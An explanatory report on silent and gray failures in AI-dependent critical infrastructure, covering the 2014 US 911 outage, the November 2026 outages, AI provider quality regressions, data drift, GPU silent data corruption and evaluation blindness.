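# Silent failure and early warning in AI-dependent critical infrastructure

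## How essential services are run and watched from a centre

Critical infrastructure means services whose loss endangers life or the economy: electricity, water, telephony, emergency calls, transport, health care and payments. Most rely on central management, which means running many sites or devices from one place, through shared software, data, updates or a shared control room. Few still have a person at each pump or switch. The operator is the organisation or person who runs the service and has to act on its alarms. An overseer supervises the operator from outside, and may be a regulator, a ministry or a client checking on its contractor.

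Central management lets a small staff run a whole network, but they know the state of the service mostly through their screens. If the information there is wrong or out of date, the service can be harming its users without the people responsible for acting on it knowing. This is a silent failure. AI is a growing part of the systems in which it can occur. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a research review from the Australian science agency CSIRO, describes large general-purpose models moving into the daily operations of energy, water, communications, transport, health care and finance.

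### One signal up, one command down

An invented but typical example is a water tank that supplies a hillside town. A pressure sensor at the bottom turns the weight of the water into a small electric current. A box on the site, the remote terminal unit, converts the current into a number, say 3.2 metres, and sends it by radio or telephone line to the control centre every few seconds. The central software there, called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), stores the number, displays it on a screen and compares it with a preset limit. If the level falls below 1.5 metres, an alarm sounds. The operator on shift acknowledges it and decides what to do.

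A monitor is any device, program or person that checks whether a system is working and raises an alarm if it is not. The alarm rule in that software is a monitor, and so are the operator and a resident who phones to complain that the tap has run dry.

The regulator is the last to receive information and sees the least of it. A water regulator normally receives periodic performance figures from the operator, and a notice when an incident is serious enough to require one, but not tank levels. By then the original measurement has passed through a sensor, a converter, a radio link, a database, an alarm rule and somebody's judgement, and a defect at any of those points can prevent a problem from being reported.

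Commands travel from the centre to the equipment, in the opposite direction to readings. When an operator clicks to start a pump, the central software sends an instruction to the remote unit, which closes a switch. Confirmation that the pump has started comes back along the same path as the readings, so an operator who cannot trust the readings cannot be sure that a command was carried out.

The centre also sends settings, including the 1.5-metre alarm limit, and software updates by the same route. A bad update sent to four hundred remote units can do more harm than a wrong command to one pump, because it can disable all the units within minutes, along with the alarms that would have shown the trouble.

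### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish a defect from the harm it can cause, and their terms for this owe much to a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* defines a failure as the event in which the service delivered departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

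Suppose silt blocks the sensor in the water tank and its reading sticks at 3.2 metres. The fault is dormant while the water is actually at 3.2 metres, because the number in the database is still correct. Overnight the town draws the tank down, and the 3.2 still stored in the database becomes an error. Pumps that should have started stay off, and in the morning the highest houses have no water, which is the failure. Throughout, the screen shows a healthy tank and no alarm sounds, because 3.2 is above the alarm threshold of 1.5.

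The chain can stop before it reaches a failure. If someone had topped up the tank for an unrelated reason, the error would have disappeared without any resident losing water. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach a system's users. A defect that is present but has not yet caused a failure is called a latent fault, and a large system may contain many of them.

Their definition measures failure against what the system is for, and not against its written specification. A service can do exactly what the specification requires and still fail the people who depend on it, in which case the operator may recognise the failure only by its consequences. (Avižienis and colleagues also use the words "silent failure", but for a system that delivers no output at all. A failure that the people in charge have not noticed is a different matter, and the output may look perfectly normal.)

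The downward path has its own faults in this scheme. Wrong settings are configuration faults. If they arise while someone is changing a running system, for instance by loading new software onto a network server, they are reconfiguration faults. A security vulnerability is also a fault, an internal defect that lets something from outside do harm. An operator who installs a security patch therefore removes one fault but may introduce another. This is why Avižienis and colleagues treat maintenance as a development process, open to the same mistakes as the original design.

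### Where AI enters

AI can control equipment, advise operators, watch for anomalies, or write and patch the software that everything else runs on. The consequences of a mistake differ a good deal between these roles.

An AI system that controls equipment is directly on the command path. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that full automation suits jobs such as balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds, where people are too slow, provided that safeguards and a fallback are in place. For restoring service after a breakdown, it recommends that a person approve each action. Its argument is general and not based on one utility's records, and operators seem to have published little about using AI to control equipment. The European Union's AI Act already classes AI "safety components" as high-risk when they are used in running road traffic, critical digital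 infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and it requires a design that people can oversee.

In the advisory role, a person decides whether to act on the model's recommendations. For example, Victoria Pillitteri, a security manager at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, said in November 2026 that the government uses AI in modelling and simulation to plan how essential services would continue if the electrical grid were compromised (MeriTalk, 2026). Advice given during such an event is riskier than advice given well ahead of it. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator who, tired of alerts and short of time, accepts an unsafe switching recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure, and so is no longer much of a check on the model.

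Cloudflare, whose network carries roughly a fifth of the internet's traffic by its own estimate, uses machine learning to watch for anomalies. One model scores how likely each visit to a customer's website is to come from an automated program. On 18 November 2025, a fault in the system that supplies this model brought down many of the company's services. According to Finance.ua's *Cloudflare пояснила причину збою, що тимчасово «поклав» половину інтернету*, a change in a database query filled the model's configuration file with duplicate entries until it exceeded a memory limit, and the software that handles customers' traffic crashed. Cloudflare's statement, which Capacity printed, describes the file as automatically generated. An inventory of "AI incidents" could reasonably include or omit the case, because the cause was an ordinary software fault rather than an error in the model's scoring.

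The software role is the newest and is growing quickly. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a congressional hearing that the Fed works closely with financial firms to understand how they use AI models to "identify and patch" vulnerabilities, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also uses AI to look for vulnerabilities. Rob Karas, a deputy branch chief there, said that an AI had found a way to run its own commands on a web application under test, and that three testers with sixty years' combined experience could not work out how, MeriTalk reported. Finding a flaw, writing the patch and installing it are separate steps, and AI may do only one of them, which matters for the American outages of November 2026.

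### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, several large American organisations lost important systems. The software engineer Hochstein (2026) listed nine in *Incidents in the news*: Microsoft 365, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Workday, Anthropic, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency (NSA), Apple and Marriott. Many people suspected an attack or a malfunctioning AI.

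The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) reported no sign of a coordinated attack, state-sponsored activity or a malign actor. Microsoft traced its outage to a Windows defect that had gone undetected since July and said that AI agents had no part in it, according to Mint's *What is ‘Code Red’ declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage*. There was a more concrete reason to suspect AI in the FAA's case, because the agency had loaded new AI tools into its systems only days before a network failure stopped departures nationwide, as Sunnucks (2026) pointed out in *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that SMART, the agency's new AI tool, played no role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*. After two congressional hearings, Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems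 That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* also concluded that AI did not appear to be to blame.

Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, agreed that nothing pointed to an attack but saw a different connection with AI. He said AI now finds vulnerabilities across enormous numbers of systems, and companies and agencies rush to patch them, "often all at once", on systems not built for that pace of change. In WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*, he compared the flaws to leaks in pipes that used to appear every month or every three months, and said there may now be a hundred in a day. He added that the staff who would usually test a patch before returning a system to service are overwhelmed. Rapid patching is hard for critical infrastructure because it has to run continuously and, according to Thapa and colleagues, normally has only short windows for testing. Microsoft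 is also under pressure to patch quickly. In a memo that Reuters saw and Mint reported, an executive complained that one urgent fix had taken five to six days to spread worldwide, and set a goal of one hour for the most urgent security problems.

So the officials and Warner were mostly answering different questions. A headline could use "AI involvement" to mean that an AI attacked a bank, that an AI malfunctioned inside the bank's systems, or that engineers too hastily patched a flaw an AI had found. The officials denied attacks and malfunctions, while Warner's explanation was about the patching. The Los Angeles Times reported that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, denied an attack and in the same remarks attributed the outages to organisations patching and upgrading old systems.

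It is much less clear how many of the outages were caused by patching. According to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*, Warner named no affected systems and gave no technical findings in his statement. He told WTVR that physical upgrades to fibre-optic lines, not patching, caused the FAA failure. The patching explanation is best supported for the NSA outage. Clayton said publicly that the agency was patching a vulnerability that researchers had found with heavy AI assistance, and Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found no other outage with an explicit public link to AI. However, the NSA itself mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance" in its statement.

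The evidence for the patching explanation at the banks is second-hand. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *Washington Sun* report that Wall Street sources gave Congress that explanation. JPMorgan has publicly blamed a software bug. Both accounts may be true, since a hasty patch can contain a bug. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes too far in presenting the patching explanation for the banks as established.

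The week may also have been less unusual than it felt. Karas's team at CISA compared it with the previous 52 weeks and saw outages "up a little bit" but no significant change, MeriTalk reported. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable" and pointed to a shared cause, such as a vendor or an update. That argument depends on a marked rise in outages, which Karas's team did not find.

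The count weakens Marlin's argument but does not refute it. Karas spoke on Wednesday 18 November about "last week", which, read literally, excludes the JPMorgan, Apple and NSA outages of that Monday and Tuesday. Even if it had covered those days, a survey of the internet could not have detected the NSA outage, because the NSA's network is not connected to the internet. The count also gives a small outage the same weight as one that grounds every flight in the country.

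An independent investigation might settle these points, but the federal Cyber Safety Review Board has had no members since January 2025. Hanson (2026) reported in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the affected organisations have largely investigated themselves instead.

The November outages were also not silent, since email stopped and aircraft stayed on the ground. Most well-documented silent failures so far were caused by conventional software, including its settings and updates, rather than by trained models. This is a judgement from individual cases, because nobody appears to have surveyed such failures by cause. The pattern may partly reflect how recently AI components entered service.

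## What counts as a silent failure

When the stuck sensor leaves the highest houses without water, the residents know at once, but the control room staff do not, and the regulator may not hear of it for weeks. A failure can therefore be silent to some of the three parties (users, operator and overseer) and not to others. Each party either knows or does not, which makes eight combinations. The following examples show how six of them could arise at the same invented water company.

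| Users | Operator | Overseer | Silent to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| know | knows | knows | nobody | A main bursts in the high street. The company repairs it and notifies the regulator. |
| know | knows | does not know | the overseer | The company restores the supply by noon and reports nothing. |
| know | does not know | does not know | the operator and the overseer | Taps run dry while the control-room screen shows a healthy tank. |
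| know | does not know | knows | the operator | Residents complain to the regulator, which has not yet rung the company. |
| do not know | knows | does not know | the users and the overseer | The control room sees that too little chlorine is entering the water, and tells no one. |
| do not know | does not know | does not know | everyone | Too little chlorine is entering the water, and the chlorine sensor has stuck as well. |

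In this report, a silent failure is one the operator does not know about, unless stated otherwise, because the operator has to restore the service. If only the overseer does not know, somebody is at least working on the repair, though nobody outside the company can check the work or warn the public. A failure that nobody knows about can last longest. Such failures are also likely to be under-represented in any collection of cases, since they are recorded only after somebody finds them. A plausible but wrong output from an AI model can cause a silent failure, just as a stuck chlorine sensor can.

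The operator knows about a failure if someone on duty has understood that users are not getting the service, even if nobody knows the cause. An alarm that nobody has read does not count as knowledge.

### Latent faults, crashes and slow failures

A latent fault has not yet caused a failure, so the operator has not missed one. A fail-stop failure is at the opposite extreme. The component works correctly until it stops, and the components around it can detect that it has stopped. Automatic protection handles fail-stop failures best because it can restart the stopped machine or send its work elsewhere.

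In a slow failure, a component keeps running but far below its expected speed. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) collected 101 reports of such hardware failures from engineers and operators, including cases of processors running at half speed because they lacked power. A slow failure is silent only if staff don't know about it.

### Gray failure and differential observability

A gray failure is a failure that affects a system's users but that the system's own health checks do not detect. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) defined the term in *Gray Failure* using incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. In their model, a system provides a service to an "app", which may be a program, a person or another system. Inside the system, an observer gathers information about whether the system is working, and a reactor acts on that information, for example by restarting a machine. The app has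 its own evidence, such as how long its requests take and whether they succeed.

Comparing the two sets of observations gives four cases:

- If the observer and the app both find the system healthy, there is no failure, though there may be a latent fault.
- If both find it unhealthy, as in a crash, the reactor goes to work.
- If only the observer finds a problem, the operator has an early warning, or perhaps a false alarm.
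- If the observer finds the system healthy while at least one app finds it unhealthy, that is a gray failure. The reactor does nothing, because it depends on the observer.

Huang and colleagues call this kind of disagreement "differential observability". It can happen with a heartbeat, a signal that a machine sends at regular intervals and whose absence triggers an alarm. If one part of a program handles customers' requests and another sends the heartbeat, the first can stop working while the second keeps running. In one type of Azure incident, rented virtual machines (computers simulated in software) lost their outside network connections. The central manager still received their heartbeats because a program on the same physical host relayed them without using the broken connection, so nothing triggered a repair until a customer complained.

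Microsoft's login service once failed in a similar way for 14 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Reveals Causes of Global MFA Outage* reports that the servers behind it ran out of resources and could not process any more requests while, in Microsoft's words, "otherwise appearing healthy in our monitoring".

Gray failures often grow out of latent faults and end as crashes. A program with a memory leak, which never releases memory it has finished with, runs normally at first. Later it slows down enough for users to notice, but the health checks don't register a problem until it eventually stops. An operator who compares users' experience with the health checks during the slowdown has a chance to step in before the crash.

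Adding spare equipment, the usual remedy for unreliable parts, can make a system less reliable. Suppose a data centre has n central switches, and each user request fans out to m servers, with each message crossing one switch at random. The chance that a request touches a particular switch is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m, which is 99.7% with 4 switches and 20 servers. If a switch crashes, the network routes messages around it. If it only loses some messages, the network usually keeps using it, and nearly every request is at risk of delay. If each switch has a 1% chance of losing messages in this way, the chance that at least one is doing so is about 4% with 4 switches and about 15% with 16. Even with 16 switches, a request that fans out to a hundred servers will almost certainly cross the faulty one.

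Huang and colleagues say that gray failure is behind most of the cloud incidents they have seen. They give no count, and their experience comes from one company, so the claim may not hold for a power grid or a telephone network. The idea has lasted, though, and Li and Huang (2024) presented further case studies from Azure in a talk also titled *Gray Failure*.

Gray failure and silent failure overlap but are not the same. A gray failure stops being silent when a customer complains to an engineer, even if every health check still shows green. A failure can also be silent without being gray, as when a health check detects it but nobody notices the result. Huang and colleagues' scheme also has no category for harm that neither the observer nor any app detects. That omission may matter little in cloud computing, but it matters for water supply, because people can drink badly treated water for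 days without noticing anything wrong.

### The 911 outage of April 2014

Just before midnight Pacific time on 9 April 2014, a call-routing centre in Englewood, Colorado, stopped passing on many of the calls to 911, the US emergency number. The company Intrado ran the centre, which used conventional software. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, investigated the outage and published its findings in *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014).

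Intrado's software reserved a line for each call to a call centre on an older type of telephone line, and numbered the reservations in sequence. Its programmers had set a maximum for that number. When the counter reached it at 11:54 p.m., the software stopped reserving lines. Calls timed out without a reply, and some callers heard a busy signal. The fault affected 81 call centres in seven states, and over 6,600 calls never got through. For up to six hours, more than 11 million people were at risk of not reaching help.

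Intrado had a second centre in Miami that could have taken over immediately. But no alarm sounded in Englewood for an hour, and when alarms began at 12:54 a.m., the monitoring software graded them "low level", a default setting that Intrado's administrator had accepted. Several thousand minor alarms followed, all for calls that were not completing. According to Washington State's 911 office, the software bundled them into a summary, and staff did not recognise how serious they were. The low grade also meant that calls did not switch to Miami automatically, which is why the FCC calls the outage a "silent failure".

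It was also silent in the sense used here, but not for the full six hours. During the first hour, callers knew that their calls were failing but Intrado's monitors registered nothing, so the failure was both silent and gray. Once the alarms began, it was no longer gray. It was still silent, even though the information had reached Intrado's screens, because nobody there had understood that emergency calls were being lost or started to fix the problem. If an unread alarm counted as knowledge, the failure would no longer be classed as silent, even though callers were no better off.

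The silence at Intrado ended when CenturyLink, the telephone company that had subcontracted the routing to it, passed on complaints from call centres in Washington. CenturyLink says it did so at 12:58 a.m., but the FCC, drawing on Intrado's timeline, puts this at around 2 a.m. If CenturyLink is right, the alarms had been going for only four minutes, so their low grade did little to prolong the silence. Most of the delay came from the hour before, when there were no alarms. If Intrado's timeline is right, staff overlooked the alarms for more than an hour.

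From then on the failure was no longer silent, because Intrado knew that calls were failing, but it took another four or five hours to find out why. Its technicians lost time because they suspected an unrelated 911 outage in Oregon. At about 6 a.m. they found the problem and manually switched the calls to Miami, which restored service almost immediately.

Some of the call centres went far longer without knowing about the outage. An emergency call centre that has lost its incoming calls may seem to be having a quiet night. A call centre in Columbia County, Washington, learned of the outage at 2:33 a.m. from a state committee. In northern California, where Verizon had subcontracted work to Intrado, no call centre noticed anything that night, and officials found out only when FCC staff contacted them during the investigation.

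The regulator treated the failure to tell call centres as a separate fault. FCC (2015) announced settlements of $16 million with CenturyLink and $1.4 million with Intrado. It found that basic safeguards would have prevented the outage and that the companies had not notified the centres in time. The lost calls reportedly included ones about a heart attack, an overdose and a break-in, but the earlier investigation had found no sign that anyone died as a result.

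### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

A defect in a fix that Microsoft wrote for its network gateways caused the Microsoft 365 outage. These gateways are the servers that receive users' connections and pass them to services such as email. Microsoft began installing the fix in July 2026 and extended it worldwide over several weeks, "during which time no issues were observed", according to a statement by the executive Charles Lamanna in Hindustan Times' *Microsoft says bug undetected in data centres since July triggered worldwide outage*. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) says Microsoft "first observed" the problem in July, but this seems to be a misreading of the same statement.

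The defect was lock contention, which iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains as many tasks queuing for one shared resource. A server with more processor cores can run more tasks at once, so the queue can grow longer. The defect did more harm on the newer, more powerful servers, but Microsoft's load tests concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores. Testing on weaker machines is normally sensible, because an update they can handle should be safe on stronger ones. The simulated traffic in the tests also differed from what the gateways later received.

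At 1:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States caused timeouts in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service. Teams automatically switched to the gateways that also carried Exchange Online, the email service, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Nearly 14% of gateway capacity was already out of use. Lamanna first attributed this to an unrelated issue from the day before, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on 20 November, attributes it to planned maintenance. The servers handled the load until North American traffic neared its daily peak, about 15 hours after the switch. Then the queues grew until servers stopped responding.

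Rerouting turned this into a worldwide outage. If 100 servers share the traffic equally and 14 go out of service, each of the other 86 carries about 16% more than usual. If 20 more fail, each of the remaining 66 carries about 52% more than usual, which makes it more likely to hit the same defect. Once 80 have failed, the last 20 carry five times their normal load. In the actual outage, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive within two hours. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the damage but failed because of what Lamanna called "a separate issue", which iTnews noted he did not describe.

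From July until 11 November this was a latent fault. Email arrived and users could log in, so even a perfect monitor of the service would have detected nothing wrong. Only a test with the right hardware and traffic could have exposed the defect. The failure itself was highly visible. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) lists problems in more than 70 countries, including cancelled operations in British hospitals, and gives the start as 16:20 UTC. Going by the times in The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage*, Microsoft realised it had a problem by about 16:30, so at most the first ten minutes or so of the worldwide outage were silent.

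The 15 hours before it are harder to classify. Some servers were already failing, and The Straits Times reports that Microsoft had "little inkling" of anything bigger. If other servers picked up the work and users lost nothing, Avižienis and colleagues would call these errors that had not yet become a failure. Microsoft's start time for the incident implies that users were unaffected until then, but the company is the only source, and outsiders would hardly notice a few dropped connections. Huang and colleagues describe an older Azure incident in which users were harmed at this stage. A storage server was nearly full, a reporting bug hid this, and the central manager kept sending it data until it crashed, restarted and crashed again. Customers' machines had errors well before the storage service detected the problem, and a cascade of failures followed. This was a gray failure, and it could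 also have been a silent one if no customer had complained.

As in the 911 outage, people knew about the failure before they understood it. Microsoft took until 19:20 UTC to establish that the problem was missing servers, not a surge in traffic, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Undoing recent updates did not help, because the defect was months old.

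### Is "silent" just another word for "badly monitored"?

A sceptic might say that a failure is silent only because nobody installed a decent alarm, and that the term makes ordinary neglect sound mysterious. *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) comes close to this view. It discusses a Microsoft security product that received incomplete data for nine months, which could have let attackers work without setting off alerts. The article argues that either the data pipeline lacked adequate monitoring, or the monitoring existed and nobody acted on it.

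Silent failures are often the result of poor monitoring. Huang and colleagues call a gray failure "extrinsic" when the observer is doing a poor job and fixing the observer would solve the problem. The 911 outage largely fits this description. Intrado later added an alarm based on the percentage of calls its centre completed in each 15-minute period, which would detect a loss of calls whatever the cause. The FCC concluded that the outage would most likely not have happened if this alarm and Intrado's other changes had been in place.

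Other gray failures are "intrinsic", because no single component has enough information about the system to detect them. If a switch only occasionally loses a message, neighbouring devices continue to treat it as working, and engineers can find the fault only by combining observations from many machines. Detection also depends on where the system is monitored from. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) describes a service that works perfectly for probes inside the data centre while its users have spent an hour trying to get through an overloaded firewall. A better alarm in the same place would not help much in such cases. On the night of the 911 outage, useful evidence came from outside Intrado. TCS, which supplied routing instructions for Comcast's emergency calls, received an alarm because the number of callers' locations being looked up by call centres was far below the number of calls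 it had routed.

"Badly monitored" also describes a standing weakness, while a silent failure is an event with a beginning and an end. A pump with no alarm may run for years without trouble. A silent failure can also happen at a pump with an excellent alarm, if the person on shift misreads it. An operator can measure how long a failure stays silent and try to shorten that time. Intrado's failure stayed silent for 64 minutes by CenturyLink's account and about two hours by Intrado's.

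Better monitoring also cannot help when an operator knows about a failure but does not disclose it. Microsoft corrected the fault in its security product on 30 November 2025 but did not tell customers until 16 March 2026. For those three and a half months, customers had no way of knowing that they should check for past attacks the product might have missed.

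## How AI components go wrong without an error message

Suppose the invented water company adds a model that forecasts the next day's demand, and runs its pumps by the forecast. The model calculates the forecast by multiplying and adding a row of numbers (temperature, rainfall, day of the week). If the weather feed breaks and the temperature is entered as 0°C in July, the model can still do the calculation. The forecast arrives within milliseconds in the right format but too low, so the pumps run too little overnight and the tank is low by the next afternoon.

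Conventional software also accepts bad data, but it more often reaches a step it cannot carry out and stops, as Cloudflare's did in November 2025. A trained model has few such steps. It returns an answer for almost any row of numbers of the right length, and a language model produces fluent text from almost any input.

Standard health checks for an online service record whether the server replies, how quickly, and how many replies carry an error code. Code 200, the web's success code, means only that the request went through. Pandey and Singh (2026) argue in *Failure Atlas* that monitoring based on these signals cannot detect a reply with the wrong contents. They searched the public bug reports of three gateways, which are programs that pass an application's requests to one of several AI companies. Dozens of reports looked relevant, but they kept only the three with a specific failure, a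 lasting primary source and a fully explained cause. All three came from one gateway, and they added two cases from their own stress tests. In two of the five cases, every standard check passed.

Five cases can show how such failures happen, but not how often. Pandey and Singh also conclude that silent failures are the most severe, but their catalogue cannot establish this because it does not record severity separately. They left severity out because they thought detectability almost determines it.

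### Drift and broken feeds

Drift is a change over time in the data an AI model receives, or in what the data mean, that makes the model's outputs less accurate. A model is trained on past examples of inputs x and true outcomes y, which follow the distribution P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x). Either factor can change after training.

Data drift is a change in P(x). If the town has a hotter summer than any in the training data, the link between heat and demand may not have changed, but the model has no training data at 38°C, so its forecast for that temperature is a guess. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x). If a new bottling plant raises the town's water demand on a hot Tuesday by 20%, the model still gives the forecast that was right before the plant opened, because the weather looks the same as last year.

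A broken data feed can look like drift even though the world has not changed. The weather service stops sending data, and the company's software fills the gap with the last temperature it received. A reading stuck at 18°C looks normal, as the tank level stuck at 3.2 metres did.

In one of Pandey and Singh's silent cases, the bad data came from inside the AI system. They were using a simulated AI provider to test a gateway that kept the histories of all its conversations in one shared store. The gateway worked almost perfectly with five simultaneous conversations, but with 100, the histories overwrote one another and the share of conversations that stayed coherent fell to about 28%. The gateway was sending fragments of other conversations to the model, yet every reply carried the success code 200. Pandey and Singh noticed only because they were also measuring whether replies fitted the conversation.

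Their other silent case came from a gateway in real use. When a model asked for two files at once, the gateway gave both requests the same number. The receiving program joined them into one garbled request and saved it. An error message appeared only at the next turn of the conversation, and it misled the developers into looking for a network problem.

Evidence from essential services is weaker. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) lists data drift, concept drift and undetected drift among the ways AI fails in energy, health care and industry. Its examples, such as a voltage spike that corrupts devices in a substation and causes an AI controller to miss signs of grid instability, are illustrations rather than documented incidents. The detailed accounts come from AI companies and the owners of large chip fleets, so a utility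 can learn from them how these failures happen, but not how often to expect them.

### When the provider changes something

A utility that rents a model over the internet can develop a new fault without changing anything itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how three bugs made the company's Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025.

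The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers configured for very long inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers raised that share, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it reached 16%. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, that user's later requests tended to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

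The second bug was a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.

The third fault had been there much longer. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks from the most likely ones. A shortcut for finding those words sometimes returned completely wrong results, and could drop the most likely word altogether. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault, but engineers removed the workaround in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

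Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from normal feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. For about three weeks, the failure went unrecognized even though users were reporting it, much as alarms went unread at Intrado. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase with the traffic change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. On 12 September, Anthropic added another affected model to its public notice of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), ten minutes before announcing that fixes for all the identified causes were in place.

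Anthropic had been running evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups throughout. It says the evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the scores were noisy. As a rough illustration of the noise, suppose a test has 1,000 fresh questions, and the model normally gets 80% right but only 60% when questions are misrouted. If 0.8% of questions are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.16 percentage points, while chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 points between runs (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013). If 16% are misrouted, the expected score falls by 3.2 points. A careful tester might notice that drop, but only if the test questions take the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

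Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the products built around its models. The models and the servers running them were unaffected. One change was meant to discard the model's old reasoning once, after a user had been away for an hour, but a bug made it keep discarding reasoning at every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Another change, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed weeks of testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop.

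OpenAI's investigation of its own programming tool was less conclusive. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that public complaints had grown since September 2025 while the main product measures showed nothing wrong. The team found no single large cause, but it did find slightly worse results on some older hardware, which it removed, and a bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

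People may also have become harder to please. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They looked only at pairs of models that had not changed, yet the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month across 1.2 million votes between May 2023 and August 2024, as Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* reports. The same voters became harsher over time, and new voters were harsher than earlier newcomers. A provider could therefore see complaints rise when its service has not changed, although the people who complained to Anthropic in August 2025 were right.

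Customers often learn very little during an incident. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice from 27 October, listed three affected components and said the company was investigating "a potential issue". Eight minutes in, a customer could not have told from the notice whether answers were slow, missing or wrong.

Running a model on one's own machines avoids unannounced changes by a provider, but not faults in the software that runs the model. *Ekka* (2026) collected 90 silent errors from the bug reports of vLLM and SGLang, two popular free programs for running language models. Twenty were still open. This sample, too, contains only errors that somebody noticed.

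### Chips that calculate wrongly

A defective chip can return a wrong result without any error signal, a fault engineers call silent data corruption. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one device in a thousand. At that rate, a company with ten AI chips has about a 1% chance of having a defective one, while a cluster of 16,000 would contain about 16. A small utility is therefore more likely to encounter the problem through a rented model than on its own machines.

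The most detailed field evidence comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI arithmetic, from ByteDance's training clusters. Error counters, temperatures and clock speeds on these chips looked the same as on healthy ones. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the cases, and 40% surfaced about a year into service, which the chips' supplier attributed to gradual wear. Some of the chips gave wrong results only in particular operations or with particular ranges of numbers, and one produced errors of less than a thousandth.

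In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved point. The first two showed sudden jumps in the training error and the next two did not. The jumps then returned, but at different steps. A software bug would normally recur in the same place, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware. ByteDance's staff have often spent days or weeks looking for a software bug before suspecting the hardware.

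All 23 chips had either failed a test or interrupted a training job, so the sample would not include a chip whose errors had no visible effect. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites two rates that may also miss such errors. Silent corruption caused 1.4% of unexpected GPU interruptions while Meta trained its Llama 3 models, but this figure leaves out any corruption that did not interrupt the work. While Google trained Gemini, a silent corruption event was reported every week or two.

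In experiments with injected errors, *TrainSDC* (2026) found that some wrong calculations fade in effect as training continues while others do lasting damage to the model, and that the largest initial disturbance is not always the most harmful. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults on a single GPU into models much smaller than commercial ones, which isolates the effect of one bad chip but doesn't show how errors spread in a cluster. According to Meta, machines in a cluster exchange corrupted values as if they were correct, and training can appear to progress for weeks or months without the model improving. Once a model is in service, one bad chip can cause it to give wrong answers to thousands of users.

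### When the quality score is wrong

Operators can score an AI's answers as well as its response times, but those scores can also miss failures. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title term for a state in which a system is failing, its measurements look the same as in normal operation, and no other signal reveals the difference. The paper cites work by M. Pandey, an engineer at Meta, in which an AI system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 through five evaluations while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

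The blindness is "incidental" if a known monitor would have caught the failure but nobody installed it, and "structural" if no available signal could have revealed it. Huang and colleagues draw much the same distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic gray failures. Fixing structural blindness requires a new source of information, such as people judging the answers.

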